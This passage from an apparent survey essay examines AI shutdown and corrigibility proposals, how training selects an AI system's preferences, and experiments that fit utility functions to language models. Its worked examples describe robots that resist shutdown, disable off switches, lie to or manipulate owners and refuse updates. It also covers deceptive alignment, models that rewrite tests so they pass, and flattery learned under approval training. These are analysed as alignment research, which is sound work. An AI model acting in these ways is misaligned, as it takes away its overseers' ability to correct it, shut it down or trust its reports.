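*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a related model, in which every act is a pair consisting of a shutdown instruction and an ordinary action. The model requires preferences about each component to be independent of preferences about the other. For example, the robot's preferences about cafés should not affect its preferences about shutdown.

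### Planning for results and for human control

Byrnes's proposal relies on a concept the AI system learns, instead of a list of forbidden acts. The system considers possible plans and gives each one two scores. In his example of a machine that makes paperclips, the first score measures how well the plan fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe", and the second measures how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". The system combines the scores and chooses a plan that does well on both.

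Byrnes suggests a weighted average "or something more complicated", and the choice matters. Suppose the coffee robot gives its three plans these scores:

| Plan | Results | Human control | Equal weights | 90% weight on results | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Lie to the owner | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Disable the switch | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 |

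The robot leaves the switch alone if it gives the scores equal weight or multiplies them, but it disables the switch if it gives results 90% of the weight. Unlike the off-switch rule, the second score can count against a lie even if nobody has listed lying as forbidden.

Byrnes argues that no ranking of end states can replace the second score. "The humans will remain in control" differs from "the humans will ultimately wind up in control", because a machine could satisfy the latter by taking power now and handing it back much later. If that history ends in the same state as one where people stay in charge throughout, any utility function over end states must give both histories the same value, even though people remain in control in only one of them.

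One reader objected that "humans will remain in control" is still a statement about the future. It is, but it covers the time while the plan is under way, and by a preference about future states Byrnes means a preference about how things stand after the plan is complete. He compares the idea to "going to the football game", which combines what we do now, what we expect to happen there and what we expect afterwards. People easily recognise plans that fit this description, and Byrnes expects future AI systems to do so too.

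Even a goal that refers to people's wishes can be dangerous if it is only about results. Byrnes warns that a machine with the goal of bringing about whatever future its overseer would prefer might resist shutdown, kill the overseer and take their brain apart to find out exactly what they preferred.

Byrnes's proposal depends on the system learning the right concept. He suggests that it could learn about human control as people do, from books and videos. If a plan led to circumstances where the features usually associated with the concept no longer occurred together, the system could rate the plan lower or ask a person. Byrnes says that this does not settle the matter and that he would not bet his life on "the humans will remain in control" being exactly the right concept, but he knows of no argument that the difficulty is fatal.

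A reader replied that a system good at making plans would look for plans that fool whatever part of it recognises human control. Byrnes answered with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. Her concept of saving the rainforest is part of how she thinks, so she is not trying to fool a detector, and she would refuse a machine that made her falsely believe she had succeeded. But her colleague Ahmed might understand the goal differently and disagree with her about, for instance, whether moving every tree and animal to another planet would count. I think this is a good reply to the charge of deliberate self-deception, but a powerful planner could still sincerely pursue a slightly wrong idea of control.

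Byrnes gives a similar answer to the worry that the system might rewrite itself to remove the second score. The system would have to plan the change, and that plan would score badly on human control. This answer does not cover changes the system makes by accident.

Byrnes accepts that a machine that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about human control. He regards this as a fact about the world, not a flaw in the design. A machine that wants people to flourish is likewise at a disadvantage against one that is free to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere to stop its factories rusting. His machine could still make long-term plans, invent things and do original research, just as people, who have both kinds of preference, were able to invent rocket engines. He is more worried that making the concept reliable might require extra precautions, such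 as human approval of each step, that would slow the system down.

Byrnes's proposal has no mathematical definition of human control, and he has said that nobody knows how to write one. He has since become somewhat more sceptical of this line of research. His argument shows that a system can plan for results and also care about other things. It is weaker evidence that such a system would remain safe if it were much more capable than people.

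### What would have happened

Two robots fetch coffee in the same way on a day when nobody goes near the off switch. One would have stood still if its owner had reached for the switch, and the other would have grabbed the owner's hand. The robots produce the same action-observation history, so any utility function over histories gives that history the same value for both robots.

A reader of Byrnes's post objected that human control is counterfactual. "Being able to turn off the AI when we want to" concerns what would happen if we wanted to turn it off, and a ranking of actual histories seems unable to express that.

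Byrnes replied with his own ranking, in which not pressing the switch is best, pressing it and having the AI turn off is second, and pressing it and having the AI stay on is worst. The reader pointed out that an AI with this ranking would have a reason to manipulate Byrnes into not pressing the switch. The ranking requires only that the press and the shutdown occur together, but we want the press to cause the shutdown.

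After describing what a person might want, Byrnes gave a version for the AI. It scores each complete history of the universe, viewed from outside, by how corrigibly the AI behaves in it. Histories in which the AI disables the switch or manipulates people score badly. The score could even depend on what the AI's own algorithm is trying to do. An AI could then choose according to this ranking.

The reader agreed that this would give corrigibility using only preferences over histories, but thought self-reference was a problem. Suppose the AI ranks highest a history in which it runs a simple program that copies its partner's last move. An AI that searches through many strategies and settles on that one is running a different program, so it can't produce that history. Byrnes started to agree, then to disagree, and ended up unsure. He added that his concept of control does involve causes, counterfactuals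 and self-reference.

I think expected utility answers more of the objection than this exchange suggests, because an agent chooses a policy before it knows whether anyone will press the switch. With the off-switch rule and a 30% chance of a press, a robot that would stand still has expected utility 7.3. If blocking the owner's hand counts as disabling the switch, a robot that would block it has 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The rule therefore favours the right disposition even on days when nobody presses the switch, unless the robot is certain that nobody will, as with the door that is never locked.

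Manipulation is harder to handle because it changes the chance that the owner presses the button. We can lower the value of histories in which the robot lies, but a true remark at a well-chosen moment may also stop the owner from pressing it. Whether this counts as manipulation depends partly on what the owner would have done otherwise, which is not in the record of what the robot did and saw. If we know exactly how the environment works, we can calculate the answer in advance and build it into the utility function, but we would need a different function for a different environment.

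Turner discusses a method that makes such a comparison automatically. Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of goals, compared with what that ability would have been if it had done nothing:

penalty = average over goals of |V(actual final state) − V(final state after doing nothing)|.

Here V measures how well the agent could pursue a goal from that state. If the owner is about to switch the robot off, doing nothing leaves it unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch greatly changes its abilities and incurs a large penalty. If the owner is going to leave the robot on, the penalty gives it no reason to shut itself down. Turner reports that this works in a fairly narrow range of situations, where the robot would be switched off almost immediately if it did nothing, and that it falls far short of full corrigibility.

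### Preferences only between histories of the same length

Elliott Thornley, who denied that there are any coherence theorems, has proposed a third approach that does not require the agent to understand human control. It grew out of his earlier theorem, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines in detail. In the theorem, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. If six conditions hold, the agent will try to prevent the press when it expects a better result from staying on, and will try to press the button when it expects a worse one.

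One of the theorem's conditions is that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to the button. The off-switch utility violates this condition, so the theorem does not apply to it. Thorstad argues that many other agents would violate it too once someone has asked them to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent that respects people's wishes may similarly care whether it ignored a request. The request is also evidence that carrying on could be harmful, which may make shutdown look better even to an agent that meets the condition.

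Thornley doubts that we can reliably train an agent to dislike resisting shutdown, because what counts as resisting depends on complicated human preferences. An agent that avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, and one that avoids it by pleasing the user is not. He therefore looks for a simpler condition, which he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is a history up to the point of shutdown, and two trajectories have the same length if shutdown comes after the same number of steps. The agent:

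- has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length;
- has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers option A to option B if it would always choose A over B, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random.

The preferences in Thornley's proposal are incomplete. A coffee robot might prefer a short errand with two cups to a short errand with one, but have no preference between either of them and a long errand with one cup. No utility function fits this pattern, since the long errand would need the same utility as both short ones, whose utilities must differ. The proposal therefore depends on preferences over histories that no utility function over histories can represent.

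A real agent is rarely certain how long it will run, so it chooses between lotteries that each give some chance to every length. Thornley extends the lack of preference to lotteries that have no lengths in common, and adds the condition that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between options it has no preference between. For example, if you don't mind which of several flavours of ice cream you get, you won't bribe the seller to make one of them more likely. He proves that these conditions imply a property called neutrality. If two lotteries give some chance to exactly the same lengths, and the first is at least as good given each length and better given at least one, the agent always chooses the first.

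Suppose the coffee robot can allow a shutdown or spend some of its time resisting it.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Cups if shutdown is early | Cups if shutdown is late | Expected cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

A robot that maximises the expected number of cups will resist. A neutral robot compares its options separately for each possible shutdown time. Whether shutdown is early or late, it makes one fewer cup if it resists, so it allows the shutdown. It can know that resisting would probably keep it running for longer, but it will not give up any cups for that.

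With further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger result that makes such agents more useful. An ordinary maximiser evaluates an option X by

Σ P(length | X) · E(u | X, length),

where E(u | X, length) is the expected utility of X if the agent runs for that length. Thornley's agent acts as though it used

Σ w(length) · E(u | X, length),

with weights w that do not depend on X. It behaves like someone who is sure that nothing they do can affect when they will die. Such a person can still save for the future. If one investment pays $1 today and another pays $3 tomorrow, an agent with equal weights for stopping before and after the second payment chooses the second (0 + 3 against 1 + 1). It will also take care not to be hit by a car, because length depends on when the agent receives a shutdown signal and not on when it stops working.

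The argument works only if resisting shutdown uses resources that the agent could have put toward its goals. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, since resisting takes time and energy. But he allows for exceptions. An agent might build a factory on top of the shutdown button because that was the best place for a factory, and so prevent shutdown without trying to. To guard against this, Thornley suggests having several independent ways to switch the agent off.

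Ignoring the chance of shutdown can also make an agent reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it will make another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Stealing brings a 99% chance of an early shutdown, against 1% for honest work. The expected total is $3 for stealing and $100 for working, but stealing yields $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so it steals. Thornley replies that we can then switch it off and retrain it, because it will not resist.

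Thorstad objects to the loss of performance, or "safety tax". He compares these agents to someone who reasons that they should not pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not having paid. In his example, an agent could collect more coins by pressing a button that makes a game last longer. A neutral agent has no preference for the longer game, however many coins the extra time would bring. The loss is real and has no upper limit, but it comes from the same indifference that removes the reason to resist shutdown. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely we think agents without this indifference are to resist shutdown when it matters. Thorstad thinks the case that they would resist is weak.

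### Acting well now and acting well later

A process preference can be about what the agent is doing now or about what it will do over its whole life. Suppose someone asks a robot a question, and a true answer will lead them to switch it off. If it lies, it will stay on and make 100 true statements later. A robot that prefers to tell the truth now will answer truthfully and be switched off, while one that wants to make as many true statements as possible will lie. The second robot's goal is about its own conduct, but it treats that conduct as a result to bring about, and it has to stay on to do so.

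One of Byrnes's readers used Achilles to draw a similar distinction. Achilles tries to act as the bravest warrior would, so he joins any battle without hesitation. If he wanted to become famous for his bravery instead, he would have to think about which battles he was likely to survive.

Byrnes argues that an agent acting on preferences about the world in ten years will almost certainly seek power, whatever it wants the world to be like. An agent with preferences about the world in five seconds will look much less power-seeking, and one with preferences only about what it is doing right now will not look power-seeking at all.

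The off-switch utility falls in between. The robot cannot make up for disabling its switch by behaving well afterwards, because its utility stays at 0. But the utility covers the whole history, so the robot also has a reason to control its future behaviour. If tomorrow's software update has a 20% chance of containing a fault that makes the robot disable the switch, and the robot's expected utility is otherwise 7.3, accepting the update reduces it to 0.8 × 7.3 = 5.84. The robot will refuse the update if it can, even though a corrigible system is supposed to let people change it.

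A preference that concerns only the present avoids this, but gives the agent no reason to keep it. A robot that cares about telling the truth now, and about having coffee next week, might rewrite itself tonight as a robot that lies whenever lying gets it coffee. Byrnes's planner would reject a comparable plan to stop caring about human control, because its second score covers everything that follows from the plan. That stability comes from caring about the future, which can also give the planner a reason to resist shutdown. If it expects another machine to take over after it shuts down, it may conclude that refusing to shut down makes people more likely to remain in control. Whether it accepts the shutdown then depends on how much its concept of control counts the refusal itself as a loss of control.

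## Which preferences training selects for, in theory

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting a neural network's parameters according to how well its outputs score, rather than by writing in the off-switch rule or any other utility function. The system ends up with whatever preferences those adjustments produce. The scores depend only on what the system does in the situations that come up during training, so preferences that lead to the same behaviour there get the same scores, even if they would lead to very different behaviour elsewhere.

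### A familiar situation and a new one

Suppose the coffee robot trains in an office where nobody touches its off switch. It can fetch coffee or idle, and it learns to fetch. Later, its owner reaches for the switch before the coffee arrives. The robot can allow the shutdown and deliver no coffee, or it can resist and deliver the coffee.

That makes four histories, which a history utility can rank in 24 ways if there are no ties. Successful training rules out the 12 rankings that put idling above fetching. Of the remaining 12, six put resisting above allowing and six do the opposite. If we give all 24 rankings equal weight at the start, the probability that the robot will resist is 1/2 both before and after training.

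Now suppose the robot's utility can depend only on whether there is coffee at the end. A robot that prefers fetching to idling must then prefer coffee to no coffee, so it will resist shutdown. Under this assumption, training in the first situation determines what the robot does in the second, but its owner would not want that behaviour. The off-switch rule fits the same training equally well, but a robot following it would allow the shutdown. What we can infer from a training run therefore depends on which utility functions we thought likely before it began.

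Real agents show the same ambiguity. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which required a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was always useful. When the experimenters supplied more keys than boxes, the agents competently kept collecting keys they could not use. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes more generally that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results later, depending on the motivation behind it.

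### Choosing at random among the goals that fit

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) made an early attempt to calculate what follows from this ambiguity. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's actions in training are optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs to a coin at the end of each level. Rewarding the agent for getting the coin and rewarding it for reaching the end of the level both fit the training, and they differ only if someone moves the coin.

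Krakovna and Kramar then assume that training gives the agent a goal drawn at random, with equal weights, from this set. The agent faces a new situation in which one action shuts it down and the others lead to states it never visited in training. The proof that it will probably avoid shutdown extends the method of Turner and Tadepalli:

1. Rewards for unvisited states have no effect on behaviour in training, so we can exchange them and still have a training-compatible goal.
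2. Take any such goal that makes shutdown best, and exchange the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state to which the agent can keep returning.
3. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other repeatedly. If it cares enough about later rewards, staying on is now better.
4. If there are n states of this kind, each goal that favours shutdown has n variants that favour staying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour staying on.

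The third step depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose the robot needs ten steps to reach a room where it can stay forever. Its discounted number of visits to that room is γ⁹/(1 − γ), which is about 3.9 when γ is 0.9 but only 0.004 when γ is 0.5. The exchange works only if this number is greater than 1.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them. One is that no reward is negative, so the agent never loses reward by staying on. If it lost a point for every minute it was running, shutdown could easily be its best option. Another is that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training. This makes the proof possible, because it means training doesn't constrain the rewards in the new situation.

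The random draw is harder to accept, because CoinRun agents carry over what they learned in the old levels to new ones. Suppose a new level has 100 squares where the agent could stay. If all the ways of assigning rewards to those squares were equally likely, the agent would head for the far end about one time in 100. Trained agents instead ignore the relocated coin and run to the end, so their goals in the new states cannot be random.

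The theorem also assigns rewards to states. If the robot could instead have any utility function over action-observation histories, and equally many histories followed each choice, the training-compatible functions would be split evenly between those that favour resisting shutdown and those that favour allowing it, as in the example with 24 rankings. Restricting goals to training-compatible ones therefore does not answer the triviality objection. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the limitation slightly differently, saying that the theorem replaces one idealisation, an optimal agent, with another, a training-compatible agent. Tarsney thinks any result that needs substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment gives only limited support for instrumental convergence.

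### How reward changes a system

To do better than a random draw, we need to know how training works. A simple reinforcement learning algorithm changes the network's parameters θ after each action by

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s).

The last part is the direction that makes action *a* more likely in situation *s*. *R* is the reward, and *α* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the changes. Doubling *R* has the same effect as doubling *α*, which is why Turner compares a reward to a learning rate.

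The formula reinforces only actions that the robot takes. Suppose the robot could earn a million points by breaking into the computer that records its rewards, but it never tries. The million points never enter the formula, so the formula does not make a break-in more likely. A robot that aimed to maximise R, however, would have a strong reason to attempt one. *The Veto Variable* therefore applies Turner's argument, that trained policies do not optimise reward, to Krakovna and Kramar's theorem as well as the earlier ones.

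Reward may still become a goal. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, compare three predictions: a powerful AI system might pursue reward for its own sake, have a collection of habits that depend on context, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. They point out that all three can produce behaviour that reinforcement learning favours. Their general principle is that we should expect an AI to have motivations that cause behaviour which leads training to select those motivations.

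The third possibility, according to Ngo and colleagues, is that training keeps reinforcing an unwanted long-term goal even though it would remove a short-term version of the same goal. Suppose a robot wants sugar on the floor. If it cares only about the present, it spills sugar during training, scores badly, and the updates remove the preference. If it wants as much sugar on the floor as possible over the next ten years, and understands that it is in training, it may fetch coffee perfectly until its developers release it. Ngo and colleagues call such behaviour deceptive alignment.

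This gives goals about distant outcomes an advantage that the random draw leaves out. But a system gains this advantage only if it first acquires such a goal and knows enough about its own training to act on it. A system that sincerely wants to do its job gets the same rewards without that goal or that knowledge.

Which motivation training selects depends on how common each one is at the start and how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* studies this with a toy model in which some reasoning aims explicitly at reward and other behaviour earns reward without considering it. The hypothesis is that more diverse training favours explicit reward-seeking, presumably because a habit helps in a few tasks while working out what earns reward helps in all of them. In the model, more diversity can compensate for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking, and the boundary past which reward-seeking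 prevails is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. If a tenfold increase in diversity made up for a hundredfold drop in probability, for instance, another tenfold increase would make up for another hundredfold drop. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns against focusing on reward alone, since several similar motivations are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

Ngo and colleagues offer two rules of thumb for which goals a system will learn. Other things being equal, it is more likely to learn goals that correlate consistently with reward, and training tends to favour simple goals over complicated ones. As an example of the second, OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed instructions in French. "Follow instructions" is a simpler goal than "follow instructions in English". This simpler goal is largely a preference about how to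 act, so simplicity does not always favour goals about outcomes.

### Imitation, approval and results

Developers of language models combine several kinds of feedback. The first stage, pre-training, is mostly imitation. The model assigns a probability to each next word in a text, and the algorithm raises the probability of the word that a person wrote. If the text describes an engineer who waits for permission before changing a program, the model scores well for predicting that the engineer waits, whether or not waiting was good for the project. The score does not depend on the effects of the model's own words.

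Imitation therefore favours the mixture of preferences that people express in their writing, including preferences about honesty and fairness as well as about results. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes 2025) describes this process as strange, because a model's prediction that a person would say something becomes its own tendency to say it. People who watch someone join a queue, by contrast, learn a fact about that person and join only if they want to. Byrnes adds that the imitation is imperfect, because much of the training text is fiction and a model may generalise in ways that no person would.

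Byrnes thinks that language models get most of their abilities this way. In a hypothetical example with guessed numbers, he puts a model's chance of writing a correct proof of a difficult theorem at 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pre-training, 1% after training on human approval and 30% after training on checkable results. Pre-training doubles the probability about 156 times and the later stages double it about 8 times, so pre-training contributes 95% of the doublings. Byrnes says that his conclusion would change if developers used much more reinforcement learning.

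Training on human approval comes next. People compare or rate the model's outputs, and the algorithm makes highly rated outputs more likely. If a person rates each step before seeing where it leads, and the algorithm credits the step with that rating only, the training favours steps that look right in themselves. This seems a natural way to teach process preferences. But if the algorithm also credits a step with later ratings, the incentive changes:

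| First step | Its own rating | Rating of the next step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the owner about a mistake | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Flatter the owner | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Flattery gets a lower rating than honesty for the step itself but a higher total, because it puts the owner in a better mood for the next rating. The robot then learns to treat the owner's approval as a result to bring about.

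Even ratings of single steps depend on what the rater can see. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that people trained to grasp a ball. It learned instead to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping. If raters reward convincing errors as well as true statements, then by the paper's first rule of thumb, being convincing correlates with reward more consistently than being truthful. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that almost every reward function in the literature will eventually produce systems that pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to do serious harm. Byrnes worries, as he explains in *Foom & Doom 2*, that a penalty for bad behaviour can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught doing bad things".

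The third kind of feedback scores only the final result. A model might write a program over hundreds of steps and receive a reward of 1 if the program passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then reinforces every step in a successful attempt, including any step where the model rewrote the tests so that they always pass.

Suppose one version of the model always works honestly and passes 60% of the time, while another cheats when it gets stuck and passes 75% of the time. If selection is proportional to reward, the odds of the cheating version rise by a factor of 75/60 = 1.25 each round. A cheating version that starts at 1% reaches about 47% after 20 rounds. If better tests made cheating useless, this advantage would disappear. Scoring by results selects against a preference about conduct only to the extent that the preference lowers the score.

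Byrnes illustrates how the stages combine with a hypothetical model whose behaviour after pre-training is 60% reliably kind, 5% kind only until it could gain by being unkind, and 35% rude or incoherent. Training on approval removes the last group but can't separate the first two, so their shares become about 92% and 8%. Training on results then favours whatever succeeds, and Byrnes expects this to increase the unreliably kind share. He accepts that developers can lose less reliability for a given gain in competence by fixing faulty tests, but he doesn't know whether they can avoid the loss entirely.

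### Grace's argument from coherence

Grace argues that there is also a general pressure towards goals that does not depend on any particular kind of feedback. She accepts Shah's point that coherence does not rule out any behaviour, but replies that it could still make some behaviour more likely. An incoherent agent may notice the problem and correct itself, its makers may correct it or select a better one, or it may lose out to coherent competitors.

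Her example of self-correction is an assistant that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a version that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for limiting use to the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 would have bought. As with the pizza trades, some utility function fits this sequence. But if the assistant wants the user to have a good membership and to save money, and just weighs these two aims differently each time, it is wasting money by its own preferences and so has a reason to change.

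Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. The other couple is stuck because one partner wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea. We expect the second couple to drive off once they agree. Similarly, a twitching robot may stop twitching if its twitches come from conflicting preferences, even though u_π fits its behaviour perfectly.

She also expects a corrected agent to resemble the original. If an agent is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen, it will more likely settle on twelve than come to prefer one exact sequence of trades. It will then pursue much the same things with less waste. Grace thinks few AI systems will end up like the twitching robot, because those with anything like preferences will probably start with ordinary ones, such as preferences about money or clicks.

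The argument applies only to a system that already has preferences about results. Grace concedes that an agent which always values red balls more on Tuesdays is not incoherent and faces no internal pressure to change. It may still face pressure from its owner, who has a reason to change it if it pays $15 for a red ball on a Tuesday when the owner would pay at most $13. But that pressure depends on what the owner wants, and an owner who wanted an honest assistant could push just as hard towards honesty. Grace also says she does not know how strong the pressure is, since hundreds of thousands of years have not made people coherent.

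The school stock market from the 2026 exchange shows the same difficulty. The reply to Byrnes was that coherent traders would soon take over from the pupils who care only about silly numbers. Suppose ten pupils start with $100 each, nine of them each lose $10 a day to the tenth, and nobody can borrow. After ten days the tenth pupil has all $1,000 and sets every price.

That reply is right about the market, because influence there depends on money. If the teacher instead removed anyone who made more than $20, the class would end up with pupils who passed up profits. Developers likewise choose the scoring rule for an AI system. Byrnes objected that the dispute is about whether advanced AI will care almost only about outcomes. Competition on results would push systems towards caring that way, while a rule that removed systems for deception, and reliably detected it, would push them away from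 it.

### Why outcomes might win anyway

Byrnes himself expects preferences about outcomes to prevail unless someone discovers a way to prevent it. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes 2026) begins by asking how an AI system could do something as difficult as running an innovative company for years. Random actions would almost certainly fail, so something must explain how the system finds good ones. Byrnes sees only two explanations that work in practice. The system may imitate people, in which case it also picks up their scruples, or it may have preferences about the future and search for actions that satisfy them. A system that searches this way uses any means available unless its designers build in something to stop it.

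Byrnes argues that imitation cannot take a system arbitrarily far beyond what people have already done. Humans invented language, science and industry with nobody to copy, and he attributes this to the search for results. He therefore expects superintelligence to be ruthless by default, whether developers build it by modifying language models or by replacing them.

Several readers doubted that these are the only two possibilities. People search for results without being ruthless, and one reader suggested that a model trained on human text might copy that combination and keep it through later reinforcement learning. Byrnes replied that a system that keeps learning for a very long time needs a test for which new ideas to keep. If the test is whether they work, he argued, each round of learning dilutes what the system took from human text.

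Another reader answered that developers could include training on good character in every round. Suppose the original training and each later round use the same amount of data, and 5% of each later round concerns character. After 99 later rounds, the original training makes up 1% of the total and the later character training almost 5%. Character training therefore need not be diluted to nothing, although its share of the data may not match its share of influence. The reader added that a system might judge new lessons by its existing values, as people often do.

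In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes considers three reasons why an advanced system might care about *nothing but* outcomes:

- **Competition between systems.** Systems that care only about outcomes might defeat the others. Byrnes replies that a system could care enough about outcomes to keep rivals from arising and still care about other things.
- **Competition within a system.** As a system reflects, its preferences about outcomes might displace the rest. He has seen no convincing argument for this, and notes that someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend applies their intelligence to being one rather than to finding loopholes.
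- **Training.** The system with the highest possible reward might be one that pursues reward and nothing else, and better methods might bring us closer to that limit. Byrnes takes this reason most seriously, but thinks it applies to rewards that score only outward behaviour. He believes human brains produce compassion through a different kind of reward, which he is trying to understand.

In response to the second reason, a reader observed that a system that dislikes killing people need not build a successor that shares this dislike, whereas a system that wants more people to be alive will want its successor to want that too. Byrnes answered that "people remain in control throughout" is a condition on the world, not the agent, so a system that cares about it has reason to give its successor the same preference, even though the condition does not concern only the distant future. Another participant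 thought that an honest agent, asked to build an honest successor, would try to do so. The first reader agreed, but said that nobody yet knows how to build preferences that stay reliable as a system becomes more intelligent.

Another reader rejected the contrast between outcomes and process, arguing that smart agents will maximise utility over whole trajectories of the world rather than over final states. On this view, pointing out that an agent could care about human control is not enough. We would have to write down the utility function, and it might be so complicated that training would be unlikely to produce it. Byrnes replied with the triviality objection, that we can predict nothing from such a utility function until we restrict it.

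Both points seem right to me, and together they make simplicity the deciding issue. How complicated "people remain in control" is depends on the concepts a system already has. Defining it in terms of atoms would take an enormous description, but a system that has learned the idea from human writing might need only a short one. Systems that begin with imitation therefore have an advantage over the pure reinforcement learners that worry Byrnes most, but only if later training makes them care about the idea rather than just recognise it.

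The argument about limits may also matter less for the first AI systems that are useful for safety research. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith argues that we do not need to build systems that we would be happy to see pursue their long-term preferences about outcomes to the utmost. He thinks alien motivations are a real danger, but a less worrying one at intermediate levels of ability, where AI systems might help to make their successors safe. For such systems, what a finite amount of training has already produced matters more than what unlimited selection would produce.

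## What experiments show about the preferences of trained systems

If a robot fetching coffee stops its owner from pressing the off switch, it may be acting to get the coffee delivered, to stay on, or to follow an instruction to let nobody interrupt the errand. Experimenters can tell these explanations apart by changing the instruction while keeping the result the same, or the reverse.

### Utilities fitted to models' answers

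Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of short descriptions of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They used 500 descriptions in all. The model had to answer A or B, and the researchers repeated questions with the options swapped to estimate how often it would choose each one. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), choosing the numbers that best matched the answers under the rule

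P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a parrot has average utility 1 and a kayak has 0, each with variance 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

A model that answered at random would rank three outcomes in a circle, as Maurice did, a quarter of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found circles in less than 1% of cases for the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. The triviality objection doesn't apply to this finding, because the fitted utilities use only 1,000 numbers to describe choices between all 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes, whereas u_π is never shorter than the behaviour it describes.

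Larger models looked more like expected-utility maximisers in other ways too. The value they put on a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Models of all sizes had a moderate preference for outcomes that gave an AI power without coercion, but dislike of outcomes that gave it power by force grew with model size. Larger models also disliked futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that the models resist such changes.

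The experiment reveals little about preferences over conduct, because the model was asked which *state of the world* it would prefer. A model that would lie to get a parrot could give the same 500 utilities as one that never would. The answers also fit a history utility that scores only the reply, for example by how well it suits a helpful assistant. Researchers could test this by telling the model in one version that its answer will bring about the outcome, and in another that the outcome will happen whatever it says.

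Several critics doubt that the fitted numbers describe one stable set of values. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models were asked for their stated preferences and could also answer that the options were equal or that it depended. They gave one of these two answers between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Some of the completeness in the earlier results may therefore come from forcing the model to choose.

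A second criticism is that the remaining circles may not be random noise around a single ranking, as the fitting method assumes. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) presents evidence that they follow a pattern, which persists when the wording and order of the options stay fixed. A person who ranks rescues sometimes by the number of lives saved and sometimes by who broke the law would show a similar pattern. We could still fit one utility function to such choices by letting it depend on which alternative was on offer, as with Herb and his Fiat shares, but it would then predict much less.

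Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show how easily a language model acquires a utility function in the formal sense. When a model must answer with a single token, it gives each possible label an internal score and picks label i with probability proportional to exp(score of i). The same rule described the lamp robot's choice between action sequences, with utilities in place of scores. If a model gives label A a score of 2 and label B a score of 1, it chooses A 73% of the time, and we can say that it maximises a noisy utility. But if we swap the gambles behind the labels and the model still gives A a score of 2, that "utility" depends on the letter rather than the gamble. Buchanan and Foster found that coherence about the economic content of a choice is clearly distinct from indifference to irrelevant features such as labels.

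### Choosing a task and having to do it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made models carry out whichever task they picked, so that their choices had consequences. They tested 20 models from ten providers, up to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 10 or 20 numbers into Roman numerals, or writing 10 or 20 crossword clues. For the same amount of text, models tended to choose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious than when it was creative. This difference was larger in more capable models.

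In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers had designed some of the questions to call for the kind of writing models produced when free to write about anything they liked. Nearly every model preferred these to real questions from the website Quora. All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not want to hear.

More capable models again produced fewer circles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and circles on the Quora-style questions. Part of this trend may come from weaker models tending to pick whichever option is in a certain position. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 on questions and −0.25 on professional tasks, which was too weak to distinguish from chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the full results, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause.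 That is reasonable for measuring incoherence, but a model whose choices stop depending on position has not necessarily acquired better-organised values.

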